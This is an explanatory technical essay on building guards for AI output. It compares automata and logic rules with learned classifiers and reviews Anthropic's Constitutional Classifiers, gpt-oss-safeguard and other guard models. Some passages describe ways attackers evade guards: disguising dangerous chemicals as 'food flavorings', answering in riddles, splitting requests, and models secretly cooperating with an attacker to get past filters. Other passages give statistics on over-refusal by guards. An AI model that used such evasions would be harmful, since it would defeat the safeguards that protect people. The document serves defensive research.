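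Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, found a similar gain in consistency with a system that turns a policy into predicates and ordinary program code. In one task, the system had to identify which items on a screen a user meant. Over five runs, 5% to 7% of its answers changed at least once, compared with 26% and 37% for two stronger models that did the whole task in one step. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Mazza and Levi note that the program's correctness depends on how another language model interpreted the policy when it labeled the training examples.

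Translating a policy into logic helps less when the predicates require judgment. On baggage fees, three of the four models that Nair and colleagues tested scored between 94% and 100% with logic, and none scored above 38% without it. They also tested a human resources policy with rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol." On that policy, the models scored between 93% and 97% with logic and about the same without it. The rules were so simple that the solver did almost nothing, and the language model made the difficult decisions in both cases.

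One of Mazza and Levi's experiments supports the same conclusion. Their program searches for the best way to split a policy into predicates. When the strongest of the three models answered the predicates for a policy on fitness coaching messages, the search ended with a single predicate. Rewording the question had helped, but splitting it had not.

Both findings fit the dosage example. Logic helps apply the two exceptions consistently, and it would help more with dozens of exceptions, but it does little to settle what counts as individual dosage advice.

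### How companies write policies now

Companies that want to use formal rules have to write their policies with the translation into logic in mind. AWS recommends writing a separate policy for each subject and putting rules in the form "if this, then that". It also recommends describing the variables in detail, including the words users are likely to choose, and calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. So even a formal policy depends on prose to define its predicates.

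Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, skip the translation and put the written policy directly into a language model's prompt. The model then has to process the whole policy for every check, so a long policy uses more tokens. In the tests by Nair and colleagues, a question about baggage fees took about 11,700 tokens with the full policy in the prompt and 1,200 with logic. For the short human resources policy, logic took more tokens, about 1,000 compared with about 500 for the prompt.

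In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and harm minimization. It kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, because it expects more capable models to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. A rule such as "block any answer that is dishonest or harmful" needs only two test nodes, but no one has formally defined either predicate.

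## How large would a learned classifier be as an automaton or decision diagram?

A classifier can be trained to detect harmful text without a formal definition of "harmful". Once trained, it is a fixed function that labels every text as harmful or not. For outputs of limited length, it therefore has a smallest automaton and a smallest decision diagram, just as a hand-written policy does. These are fairly small for a simple keyword score, but for some transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, they are too large for any computer to store.

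### Weighted keyword scores

The simplest learned classifier gives each keyword a weight, adds up the weights of the keywords that occur in a text, and blocks the text if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose detectors have already set one flag for each of n keywords, and the weights are non-negative integers that add up to W. A diagram that tests the flags one by one only has to track the running total, which lies between 0 and W. Each flag therefore needs at most W + 1 test nodes, and the whole diagram needs at most n(W + 1), whatever the order of the flags. For 1,000 keywords with a total weight of 10,000, that is about 10 million nodes, or 160 MB at 16 bytes per node.

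The actual diagram is often much smaller, because the verdict is settled once the total reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 500, each flag needs at most 500 nodes, so 500,000 nodes are enough. Negative weights don't change much, because subtracting 3 when a word occurs is the same as adding 3 when it doesn't and raising the threshold by 3.

The size of a DFA that reads the text itself depends on whether a keyword adds its weight to the score every time it occurs or only once. If it adds its weight every time, a DFA that reads whole words needs at most 501 states for a threshold of 500. If it counts only once, the DFA can need exponentially many states, for the same reason that a DFA enforcing a limit on the number of different flagged words can.

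Training usually produces weights with many decimal places. We can multiply them by a power of ten and round to integers, but each extra decimal place we keep makes W about ten times as large. If 1,000 keywords have an average weight of 1, keeping one decimal place gives the bound of 10 million nodes above, and keeping four raises it to 10 billion.

Much of this precision may be unnecessary. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes a score with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52. Changing the weights to 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold to 1 leaves the verdict the same for all eight possible inputs.

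They also trained single neurons, which compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 black or white pixels. Average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. A diagram built from rounded weights may disagree with the original classifier on some inputs, but a company can avoid this by deploying the rounded classifier instead.

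### Weights that force exponential growth

Some weighted sums need exponentially large diagrams. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima (1994), in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, begin with an example that uses each of the weights 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n/2 − 1) twice and sets the threshold to half the total. The score is then the sum of two binary numbers. The diagram is small if it alternates between the bits of the two numbers, but it needs 2^(n/2) nodes at a single level if it reads all of one number before the other.

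In a second example, no ordering of the flags gives a small diagram. The n = k² flags form a square grid, where k is even. Each row and column has its own power of two, and a flag's weight is the sum of the powers for its row and column. The threshold is again half the total weight.

Whatever order the diagram tests the flags in, at some point it has tested flags from half the rows or half the columns. Suppose it is half the rows. Switching one tested flag in each of these k/2 rows on or off gives 2^(k/2) different running totals. For each total, some setting of the remaining flags brings the score exactly to the threshold. The same setting leaves any smaller total below the threshold, so no two totals can share a node. The diagram therefore has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes.

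For 1,024 flags, this bound is only 65,536 nodes. For 10,000 flags it is about 10^15, but the largest weights have 60 digits, far more than the roughly 16 significant digits of a standard 64-bit number. *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* (Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima) proves a stronger bound, whose exponent grows almost in proportion to n, and shows that sorting the flags by weight isn't enough to find a good order.

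### Compiling trained classifiers

Researchers have compiled several small trained classifiers exactly. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts with a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The classifier treats each vote as separate evidence and amounts to a weighted sum.

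They also proved that compiling such classifiers is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a weight that is added to the score if a feature is present and subtracted if it is absent. Reversing all the features reverses the sign of the score, so exactly half of all inputs have a positive score if no equal split exists, and fewer than half do if one exists. A diagram makes these inputs easy to count, so a fast compiler would give a fast way to solve the splitting problem. This result doesn't contradict the n(W + 1) bound because the hard cases involve large numbers.

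Shi and colleagues then compiled whole neural networks. They restricted every neuron's inputs and output to 0 or 1, so that each neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold. They built a diagram for each neuron, connected the diagrams in the same way as the neurons, and compiled the resulting circuit into an SDD, the more flexible kind of diagram described earlier.

| Classifier | Binary inputs | Accuracy | Diagram | Nodes |
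|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party from votes | 16 | 91.0% | ordered | 630 |
| Digit 0 or 1 | 256 | 98.74% | SDD | 5,900 |
| Digit 1 or 2, first network | 256 | 98.18% | SDD | 1,298 |
| Digit 1 or 2, second network | 256 | 96.93% | SDD | 203 |

The diagrams are tiny compared with the 2^256 possible images, but we can infer little from them about text classifiers. A binary image of 256 pixels holds only as much data as 32 bytes of text. The networks were also very simple. Each neuron in the first two layers took its input from a small patch, and the last neuron had only nine inputs.

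Still, the diagrams revealed behavior that testing had missed. In one image of a 0, three white pixels guaranteed the answer "0", whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. The two networks for 1 and 2 had similar accuracy, but averaged over all possible images, it took 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's.

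Later work has mostly studied binarized networks, whose weights are also limited to two values. Each neuron is then a counting threshold, which has a small diagram under any variable order. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses this to build diagrams for such networks, but only for a chosen region of inputs. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also builds diagrams neuron by neuron. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) instead uses integer programming to check whether small changes to a given input can change the network's answer.

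Exact compilation remains difficult even for ordinary logical formulas. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that the compiler d4 can compile the rules of six-by-six Sudoku but not those of nine-by-nine Sudoku, and that no SDD compiler can compile the six-by-six rules.

### Extracting automata from networks

Recurrent neural networks are closer to automata because they read a text one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers. If the list has D numbers of k bits each, the network is a DFA with at most 2^(kD) states. For 100 numbers of 32 bits, this upper bound is more than 10^963, but many of these states may be unreachable or equivalent.

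Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, looked for smaller automata with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It applies the Myhill-Nerode test to a growing sample:

1. Keep a list of prefixes and a list of continuations, and run the network on every combination.
2. Give two prefixes the same state if the network's verdicts agree for all the listed continuations.
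3. Build the DFA and look for a text on which it disagrees with the network.
4. If there is one, use it to add a continuation that separates more prefixes, and repeat.

The third step is the hard one because nobody can test every text. Weiss and colleagues divided the network's possible lists of numbers into regions and treated each region as a state of a second automaton. Whenever the two automata disagreed on a text, they ran the network on it. If the DFA was wrong, that text was the counterexample. Otherwise, they divided the regions more finely.

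This worked well on simple languages. For networks trained to imitate random ten-state DFAs over three letters, most extracted DFAs had 10 or 11 states, although one had 155. On average, they agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test texts, including texts of 1,000 letters. But complete agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

The method had more trouble with a network trained to recognize simple email addresses. The network made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the search quickly found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, the DFA had 134 states and predicted the network's outputs on the training examples hardly better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

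Transformers are harder to convert because they process all positions of a text at once and have no running state. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate each transformer, then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network. On 8 of 16 simple languages, the DFA agreed with the transformer on every text in the data. The worst case was binary numbers divisible by three, for which three states are enough, but the transformer hadn't learned the rule. The extracted DFA had about 30 states and matched the transformer only 69% of the time.

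*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that such a DFA describes the imitation rather than the transformer, and extracts Moore machines directly from transformers instead.

### How a small transformer can require a huge automaton

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some transformers are doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton, even a nondeterministic one.

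They study a simplified kind of transformer with hard attention. In each attention layer, every position scores the positions it can attend to and copies information from the one with the highest score. If several positions tie, it uses the leftmost or the rightmost. Ordinary transformers take a weighted average over many positions. The simplified model doesn't number the positions, but it can restrict attention to earlier or later ones. The output at the last position is the verdict.

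The proof builds a transformer that accepts only extremely long texts:

1. Every text must consist of blocks, each with an N-bit number, a symbol and the separator #. For N = 4, a text might start with 0000a#0001b#0010a#.
2. At each #, the transformer collects the N bits of that block. Attention finds the previous #, and the transformer checks that the number has increased by one. After 1111, the count starts again at 0000. Each full count forms a row of 2^N blocks.
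3. Attention also finds the latest earlier # with the same number. The score counts matching bits, so a block with an identical number always beats one with a different number. This block is in the same column of the previous row.
4. The transformer can therefore check that each symbol fits the one to its left and the one above it. These two checks are enough to verify a written record of a computation that uses about 2^N cells of memory, with one row for each step.
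5. The computation is a counter with 2^N binary digits that runs from all zeros to all ones. It takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, so every accepted text has at least that many rows.

The text contains the large number, and the transformer only checks that each row follows from the one before, without storing the number itself. The transformer's size therefore grows only polynomially with N, while the shortest accepted text has more than 4 billion rows for N = 5 and more than 10^308 for N = 10.

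An automaton for the same texts needs more states than the shortest accepted text has characters. Otherwise, it would visit some state twice while reading that text, and cutting out the part between the two visits would leave a shorter accepted text, which is impossible.

The gap is one exponential smaller for recurrent networks with fixed precision. A network with b bits of state is an automaton with at most 2^b states, so it needs at least about 2^N bits to match the transformer. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about time, must also be exponentially larger than the transformer.

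The gaps can't get much larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the numbers inside a hard-attention transformer need at most polynomially many bits, so they can take at most exponentially many values. An LTL formula of at most exponential size can enumerate these values layer by layer and describe which position attention selects. Converting the formula into an NFA adds a second exponential, and making the NFA deterministic may add a third.

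### Compact policies in both directions

The texts in this proof are too long for any real system to write. If outputs have at most a million characters, the transformer for N = 5 accepts none of them, so a one-state DFA gives the same verdicts.

But the earlier ban on ending a text with a code from its own list shows a similar gap for DFAs on texts of ordinary length. With 10-bit codes, a DFA needs more than 10^308 states to enforce the ban, although a list of all 1,024 codes takes only about 11,000 characters. A transformer needs only a few layers of modest size, because it can use attention to look for an earlier code with the same bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove more generally that every LTL formula has an equivalent hard-attention transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

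Transformers aren't always more compact than automata. A two-state DFA can check whether a text contains an even number of a's, but no hard-attention transformer of this kind can do so for texts of every length.

A transformer with numbered positions can simulate any DFA on texts of limited length. It can combine the effects of neighboring symbols on the DFA's state, then those of neighboring pairs, and so on, doubling the length covered in each layer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that r + 2 layers are enough for texts of up to 2^r − 1 symbols.

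For the four-state "cat" machine, this construction needs 22 layers to cover about a million bytes and a vector of only 65 numbers at each position. But the width of one part of each layer grows with the square of the number of states. For the 27,900-state machine that detects 10,000 Japanese words, that part would be about 23 billion numbers wide, while the machine itself takes up 440 KiB. Other transformers for the same list may be much smaller, but an automaton is already a good choice for this kind of policy.

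### Why compact classifiers are hard to verify

Someone verifying a guard might ask whether it blocks any text at all, or whether two versions give the same verdict on every text. For DFAs, both questions can be answered in polynomial time. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both are EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers, meaning they are among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

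The proof for the first question uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of square tiles with numbered edges can fill a grid 2^N columns wide and any number of rows high, so that touching edges match. It is EXPSPACE-complete. The transformer described above can check a written solution, because matching edges only requires comparing each tile with its neighbors to the left and in the previous row, so it accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In the other direction, an algorithm can translate any hard-attention transformer into an LTL formula of exponential size and check it using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

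Unlike NP-hardness results, this one rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P ≠ NP, because some EXPSPACE problems provably have no such algorithm. Bergsträßer and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for transformers with ordinary averaging attention and no fixed limit on precision.

A length limit makes the questions easier in theory. Finding a text on which two classifiers disagree is then an NP problem, so engineers can use a SAT solver, as they do for circuits. The search can still take far too long. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress on verifying simpler feedforward networks, but say transformers remain largely out of reach. They suggest looking for restricted kinds of transformer that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify.

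### From the theorem to trained classifiers

These worst-case results don't give the size of the automaton for any particular trained classifier. They also don't show that a small transformer can implement a real content policy, such as a ban on individual dosage advice, or that no small automaton can. Without a formal definition of the policy, nobody can apply the Myhill-Nerode test to it.

The model also differs from real transformers. Earlier work shows that transformers with ordinary attention and fixed precision can recognize only languages that hard-attention transformers can also recognize. But they may need to be larger than hard-attention transformers, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact they can be.

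Training might also fail to find a compact solution that exists. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) trained transformers on three small formal languages. The transformers learned two perfectly but never scored above 98.3% on the third, which Li and Cotterell's theory says such transformers cannot express. On a content policy, a score of 98.3% could be mistaken for success, because there is no formal definition to show that the remaining errors come from the network and not from the labels.

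Converting a classifier into an automaton wouldn't correct such errors. An exact automaton for the email network would also accept "25.net".

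## Which policies must be left to a learned classifier?

Companies use learned classifiers when an automaton that enforces the policy exactly would be too large to build, when nobody can define the policy's predicates formally, or when a formal rule would take more work than it is worth. Only the lack of a formal definition makes a classifier hard to avoid. Most policies with enormous automata also have short programs that enforce them exactly. If no efficient program can enforce a policy exactly, a classifier can't either, because a classifier is an efficient program.

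### When the exact machine is too large

Two earlier examples, the hospital's word pairs and the matching 100-bit strings, need enormous DFAs, but short programs can check them. Replacing those programs with a classifier would only add errors.

Any guard needs a lot of memory to represent a large private list exactly, about 12.4 GB for a billion random 16-byte records. A network with three billion 16-bit parameters takes up only 6 GB, so it can't represent most such lists exactly, however long it trains.

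A classifier is more useful for policies on what code does, which are undecidable in general. Running the code first may take too long, but many harmful programs resemble earlier ones, so even an inexact classifier can catch some of them.

Some harmful content may have no efficient filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for every language model there is a second model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm but cannot be told apart from the first model's outputs by any efficient filter. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, as long as its running time is polynomial.

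The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to create but that nobody can solve in much less than a chosen amount of computing time. Under the same assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that some models respond to harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell apart from harmless ones. If the model secretly cooperates with the attacker, polynomial-time prompt filters fail even if they are slower than the model, and the proof requires only weaker cryptographic assumptions.

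These results cover every efficient filter, whether it is an automaton, a set of logical rules or a neural network, so they give no reason to prefer a classifier to a formal rule. They show only that such models and definitions of harm exist, and the definition of harm comes from the proof, not from any company's policy. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

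Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. Their conclusion leaves open whether guards that read the internals can guarantee it.

### When nobody can write the predicate down

Harassment, incitement and individual dosage advice have no formal definition that matches what people mean by them. Nobody has proved that a small definition is impossible, but companies currently have to rely on prose and examples.

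*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) prints Anthropic's written policy on chemical weapons, whose forbidden subjects include acquiring, producing and weaponizing chemicals from the schedules of an international treaty. A phrase list can detect the chemicals' names, but it can't detect "scaling up production", because the same steps and words occur in ordinary chemical engineering.

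OpenAI ran into the same problem with its policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. It noted that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and it published the policies as prompts for a language model, not as formal rules.

Whether an output is harmful can also depend on the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" or to answer in riddles. The output looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt, so a policy that forbids it has to cover pairs of prompts and outputs. A formal rule can read the prompt too, but its author would have to anticipate every code an attacker might use.

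Disguises of this kind make the model less useful to the attacker. On difficult science questions, one attack that split up the request and disguised the output lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### When a formal rule costs more than it is worth

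A ban on telephone numbers is easy to formalize for one country. A rule that covers every country's formats and numbers spelled out in many languages would be much longer and would need maintenance. A classifier trained on examples may be good enough if an occasional miss does little harm.

Suppose the formal rule costs $4,000 to write, and the classifier makes one more mistake than the rule in every 1,000 outputs. If each mistake costs 10 cents, the rule pays for itself after 40 million outputs. If each mistake costs $100, as it might in a payment system, it pays for itself after 40,000.

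Translating the policies discussed earlier into logic helped a great deal with airline baggage fees but hardly at all with the short human resources policy.

Companies can also give a language model the written policy instead of labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk, or when speed matters less than good, explainable labels. Any of these conditions can hold even if the policy could be written as a formal rule.

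### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers begin with a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in plain English. Sharma and colleagues turned it into guards as follows:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other steps translated and paraphrased these examples and added known methods of attack.
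3. Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the results, one to check prompts and one to check outputs.
4. The output classifier computes a score after every token. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The permitted subjects matter as much as the forbidden ones, because the classifier learns what to allow from examples of harmless chemistry. An early version, which Anthropic tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Paid testers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to almost all forbidden questions in a subject.

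The improved version blocked 95% of attempts in an automated test on chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. The test used attack methods that the classifiers hadn't trained on. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

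An output classifier that runs during generation may also stop an answer too late. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 117 answers already contained harmful information when the system stopped them.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the prompt and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they had a smaller model screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to the larger model. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening by computing a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes.

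The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
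| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. If the original classifiers used about as much as those that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three newer systems, less than half the rate for the original, but the counts are too small to rank the three. The bounties and some of the questions also changed between tests.

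No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A new classifier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), but that figure doesn't show how well it handles unknown techniques. A month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Most of the earlier biology blocks were apparently unnecessary by Anthropic's revised standard.

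### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text, reasons about them, and outputs a label. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and the smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. The larger version fits on a single H100 processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

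OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every policy's label was right. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, slightly above the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on each policy separately would be higher. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% per policy. The report doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate.

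OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines.

Several guard models from 2026 reduce this cost:

- Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a model with 3 billion parameters that runs on one processor with 16 GB of memory. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the model computes a score without writing out any reasoning.
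- *AdaGuard* (2026) trains models of about 4 billion parameters to reason only when it helps. In one experiment, reasoning on about a third of the policies was as accurate as reasoning on all of them. Overall, AdaGuard scored about as well as the 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.
- Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents an open model that answers many policy questions in one pass, at a roughly constant cost for a given prompt length.

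The guarded model can also assess its own conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to write a brief safety report. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

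These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count mistakes that both classifiers make. Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. That may be acceptable for choosing what to review, but a guard that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block harmless ones.

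Guards of similar size can make very different errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several on the same collection of benchmarks:

| Guard | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis, 7 billion | 18.7% | 16.7% |

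Some of these differences come from the guards' different thresholds. Llama Guard flags fewer harmless texts than WildGuard but misses more harmful ones. WildGuard does better than Aegis in both columns, so thresholds can't explain every difference. The false-alarm rates are far higher than the refusal rates in Anthropic's production system, partly because ordinary traffic contains few borderline cases.

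### Short policies and large models

Anthropic's policy on chemical weapons lists its forbidden subjects in about 150 words. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a guide to OpenAI's model, reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. An English policy of 500 tokens takes up roughly 2 KB. Shieldstral's 3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 6 GB, which is three million times as much.

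The policy can be this short because the model already contains what the policy leaves out, such as what the words mean and how people usually phrase a threat. One model can apply thousands of policies, so each new policy adds only 2 KB. A DFA contains everything it needs to apply its policy, so a fair comparison would count the model's size once and add the length of each policy.

A larger model often applies the same policy more reliably, though it doesn't express a longer one. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and robustness against jailbreaks rose with size. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests guards on several kinds of media, a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 32.3 and one with 311 billion scored 91.9. But a guard with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, scored 86.0, so training can partly replace size.

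Anthropic's probe shows how hard it is to say which parts of a system belong to the guard. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a similar probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would have about 188,000 weights and take roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate model with 4 billion parameters. But the probe can't process text on its own. It uses the internal activations of a model with 27 billion parameters, so it adds little computation only because that model is already running.

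None of these sizes is a proven minimum, because the policies have no formal definition.

### Combining rules and classifiers

A common design first applies exact rules that take little compute, then runs a classifier on whatever they don't block. The guard blocks an output if either one flags it. The guard therefore blocks every text the rules forbid, whatever the classifier does. The classifier can still miss other violations or block permitted texts, so the guard as a whole isn't exact.

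Coop, a free moderation tool from the organization ROOST, works in a similar way for images and video. It compares uploads with known child abuse material using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when someone slightly alters an image. In November 2026, it added an OpenAI classifier for material that isn't on any list, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). People review what the system flags. The Chinese standard similarly combines keyword libraries for 17 risks with classification models for all 31.

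A cascade of classifiers saves money by sending only flagged texts to the next stage. In Anthropic's two-stage version, the small model cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The average cost was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the larger model on every exchange. However, the larger model can't catch an attack that the small one misses, so Anthropic set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

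Classifiers can also supply the predicates for a formal rule, as in the translated policies described earlier. The logic is then exact, so the verdict is always right if the classifiers evaluate the predicates correctly, but a classifier error can make the verdict wrong.

Suppose a policy forbids an output if it names a patient, states a diagnosis, and attributes that diagnosis to that patient. A classifier answers each of these three questions correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, and a guard blocks the output if all three answers are yes. The guard catches a violation only when all three answers are correct, which has a probability of 0.98³, or about 94%. It therefore misses about 6 in 100 violations, even though it combines the answers correctly. With ten such questions, it would miss about 18 in 100.

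The guard would catch between 94% and 98% of violations, however much the three errors overlap. It would catch 98% if the errors always occurred on the same outputs, and 94% if they never occurred together. Independent errors give a rate close to 94%.

The false alarm rate depends on how close an output is to breaking the rule. If none of the three conditions holds, the guard blocks the output only when all three answers are wrong, about 8 times in a million. If two conditions hold and the third doesn't, it blocks the output about 1.9% of the time. A test set with few near misses will therefore understate the guard's false alarm rate.

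A guard catches more violations when exact detectors replace some of its classifiers. If a phrase list recognizes the patient's name and the diagnosis without error, only the attribution is uncertain, and the guard catches 98% of violations. Companies therefore have a reason to formalize whatever predicates they can, even if one predicate still needs a classifier.

These percentages are averages over a test set, and an attacker will look for outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected harm. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attackers get a forbidden output past the classifier, and each success causes at least $1 million in harm. The expected harm is then at least $50 per use, however small the classifier's average error is.

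### Which policies need a classifier

The table lists the smallest practical representation known for each kind of policy, with sizes from the earlier examples.

| Policy | Best known representation | Size | Classifier needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase lists | Phrase machine | At most one state per character, plus one; 27,900 states for 10,000 Japanese words | No, but paraphrases get through |
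| Formats | DFA | 12 states for a Social Security number; at most 2,459 for the function-call schemas tested | No |
| Bounded counts | DFA that counts words | t + 2 states for a limit of t | No, if a list defines the words |
| Many interacting pairs | Phrase machine with one bit per word | At most 321 states and 40 bits for 20 pairs, instead of 3.5 billion states | No |
| Equality of distant passages | Program that stores the first passage | A little over 100 bits of memory for 100-bit strings, instead of 2^100 states | No, unless a paraphrase counts as equal |
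| Large private lists | Compressed list, or a Bloom filter if some false alarms are acceptable | About 12.4 GB for a billion random 16-byte records; 1.8 GB with 0.1% false alarms | No, and a classifier can't beat the minimum |
| Actions from a fixed set | DFA that reads actions | 2 states | No, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| Intent or harm in context | Language model with a written policy | A few hundred words, plus a model with billions of parameters | Yes, with current knowledge |

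A classifier could replace the exact guard in most of these rows, and some transformers can use attention to represent certain comparisons very compactly. But a trained classifier lacks the guarantee that makes the formal versions useful.

### Narrower outputs and controlled actions

Advocates of formal rules can reply that companies often need a classifier only because they let a model write anything. If a company limits the model to a few kinds of output, a small exact rule may be enough.

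The health website that wants to avoid individual dosage advice could have the model only choose a medicine from a list, and have an ordinary program print the official label. A phrase machine can check the choice. Nobody has to define "individual dosage advice", because the model can't give it. The drawback is that readers can't ask how the label applies to their own situation.

A company can control an AI agent's actions instead of judging its text. If a bank's payment system accepts only transfers below $100 to approved accounts, the bank doesn't have to determine whether an agent's message shows an intention to steal. Amer and colleagues prefer such controls to judging an agent's text before the agent acts.

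A list of forbidden actions works only if it covers the harm. Amer and colleagues point out that some harmful programs use only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and that the harm lies in what they write. Many small transfers can also add up to a theft, although a limit on the daily total would be easy to include.

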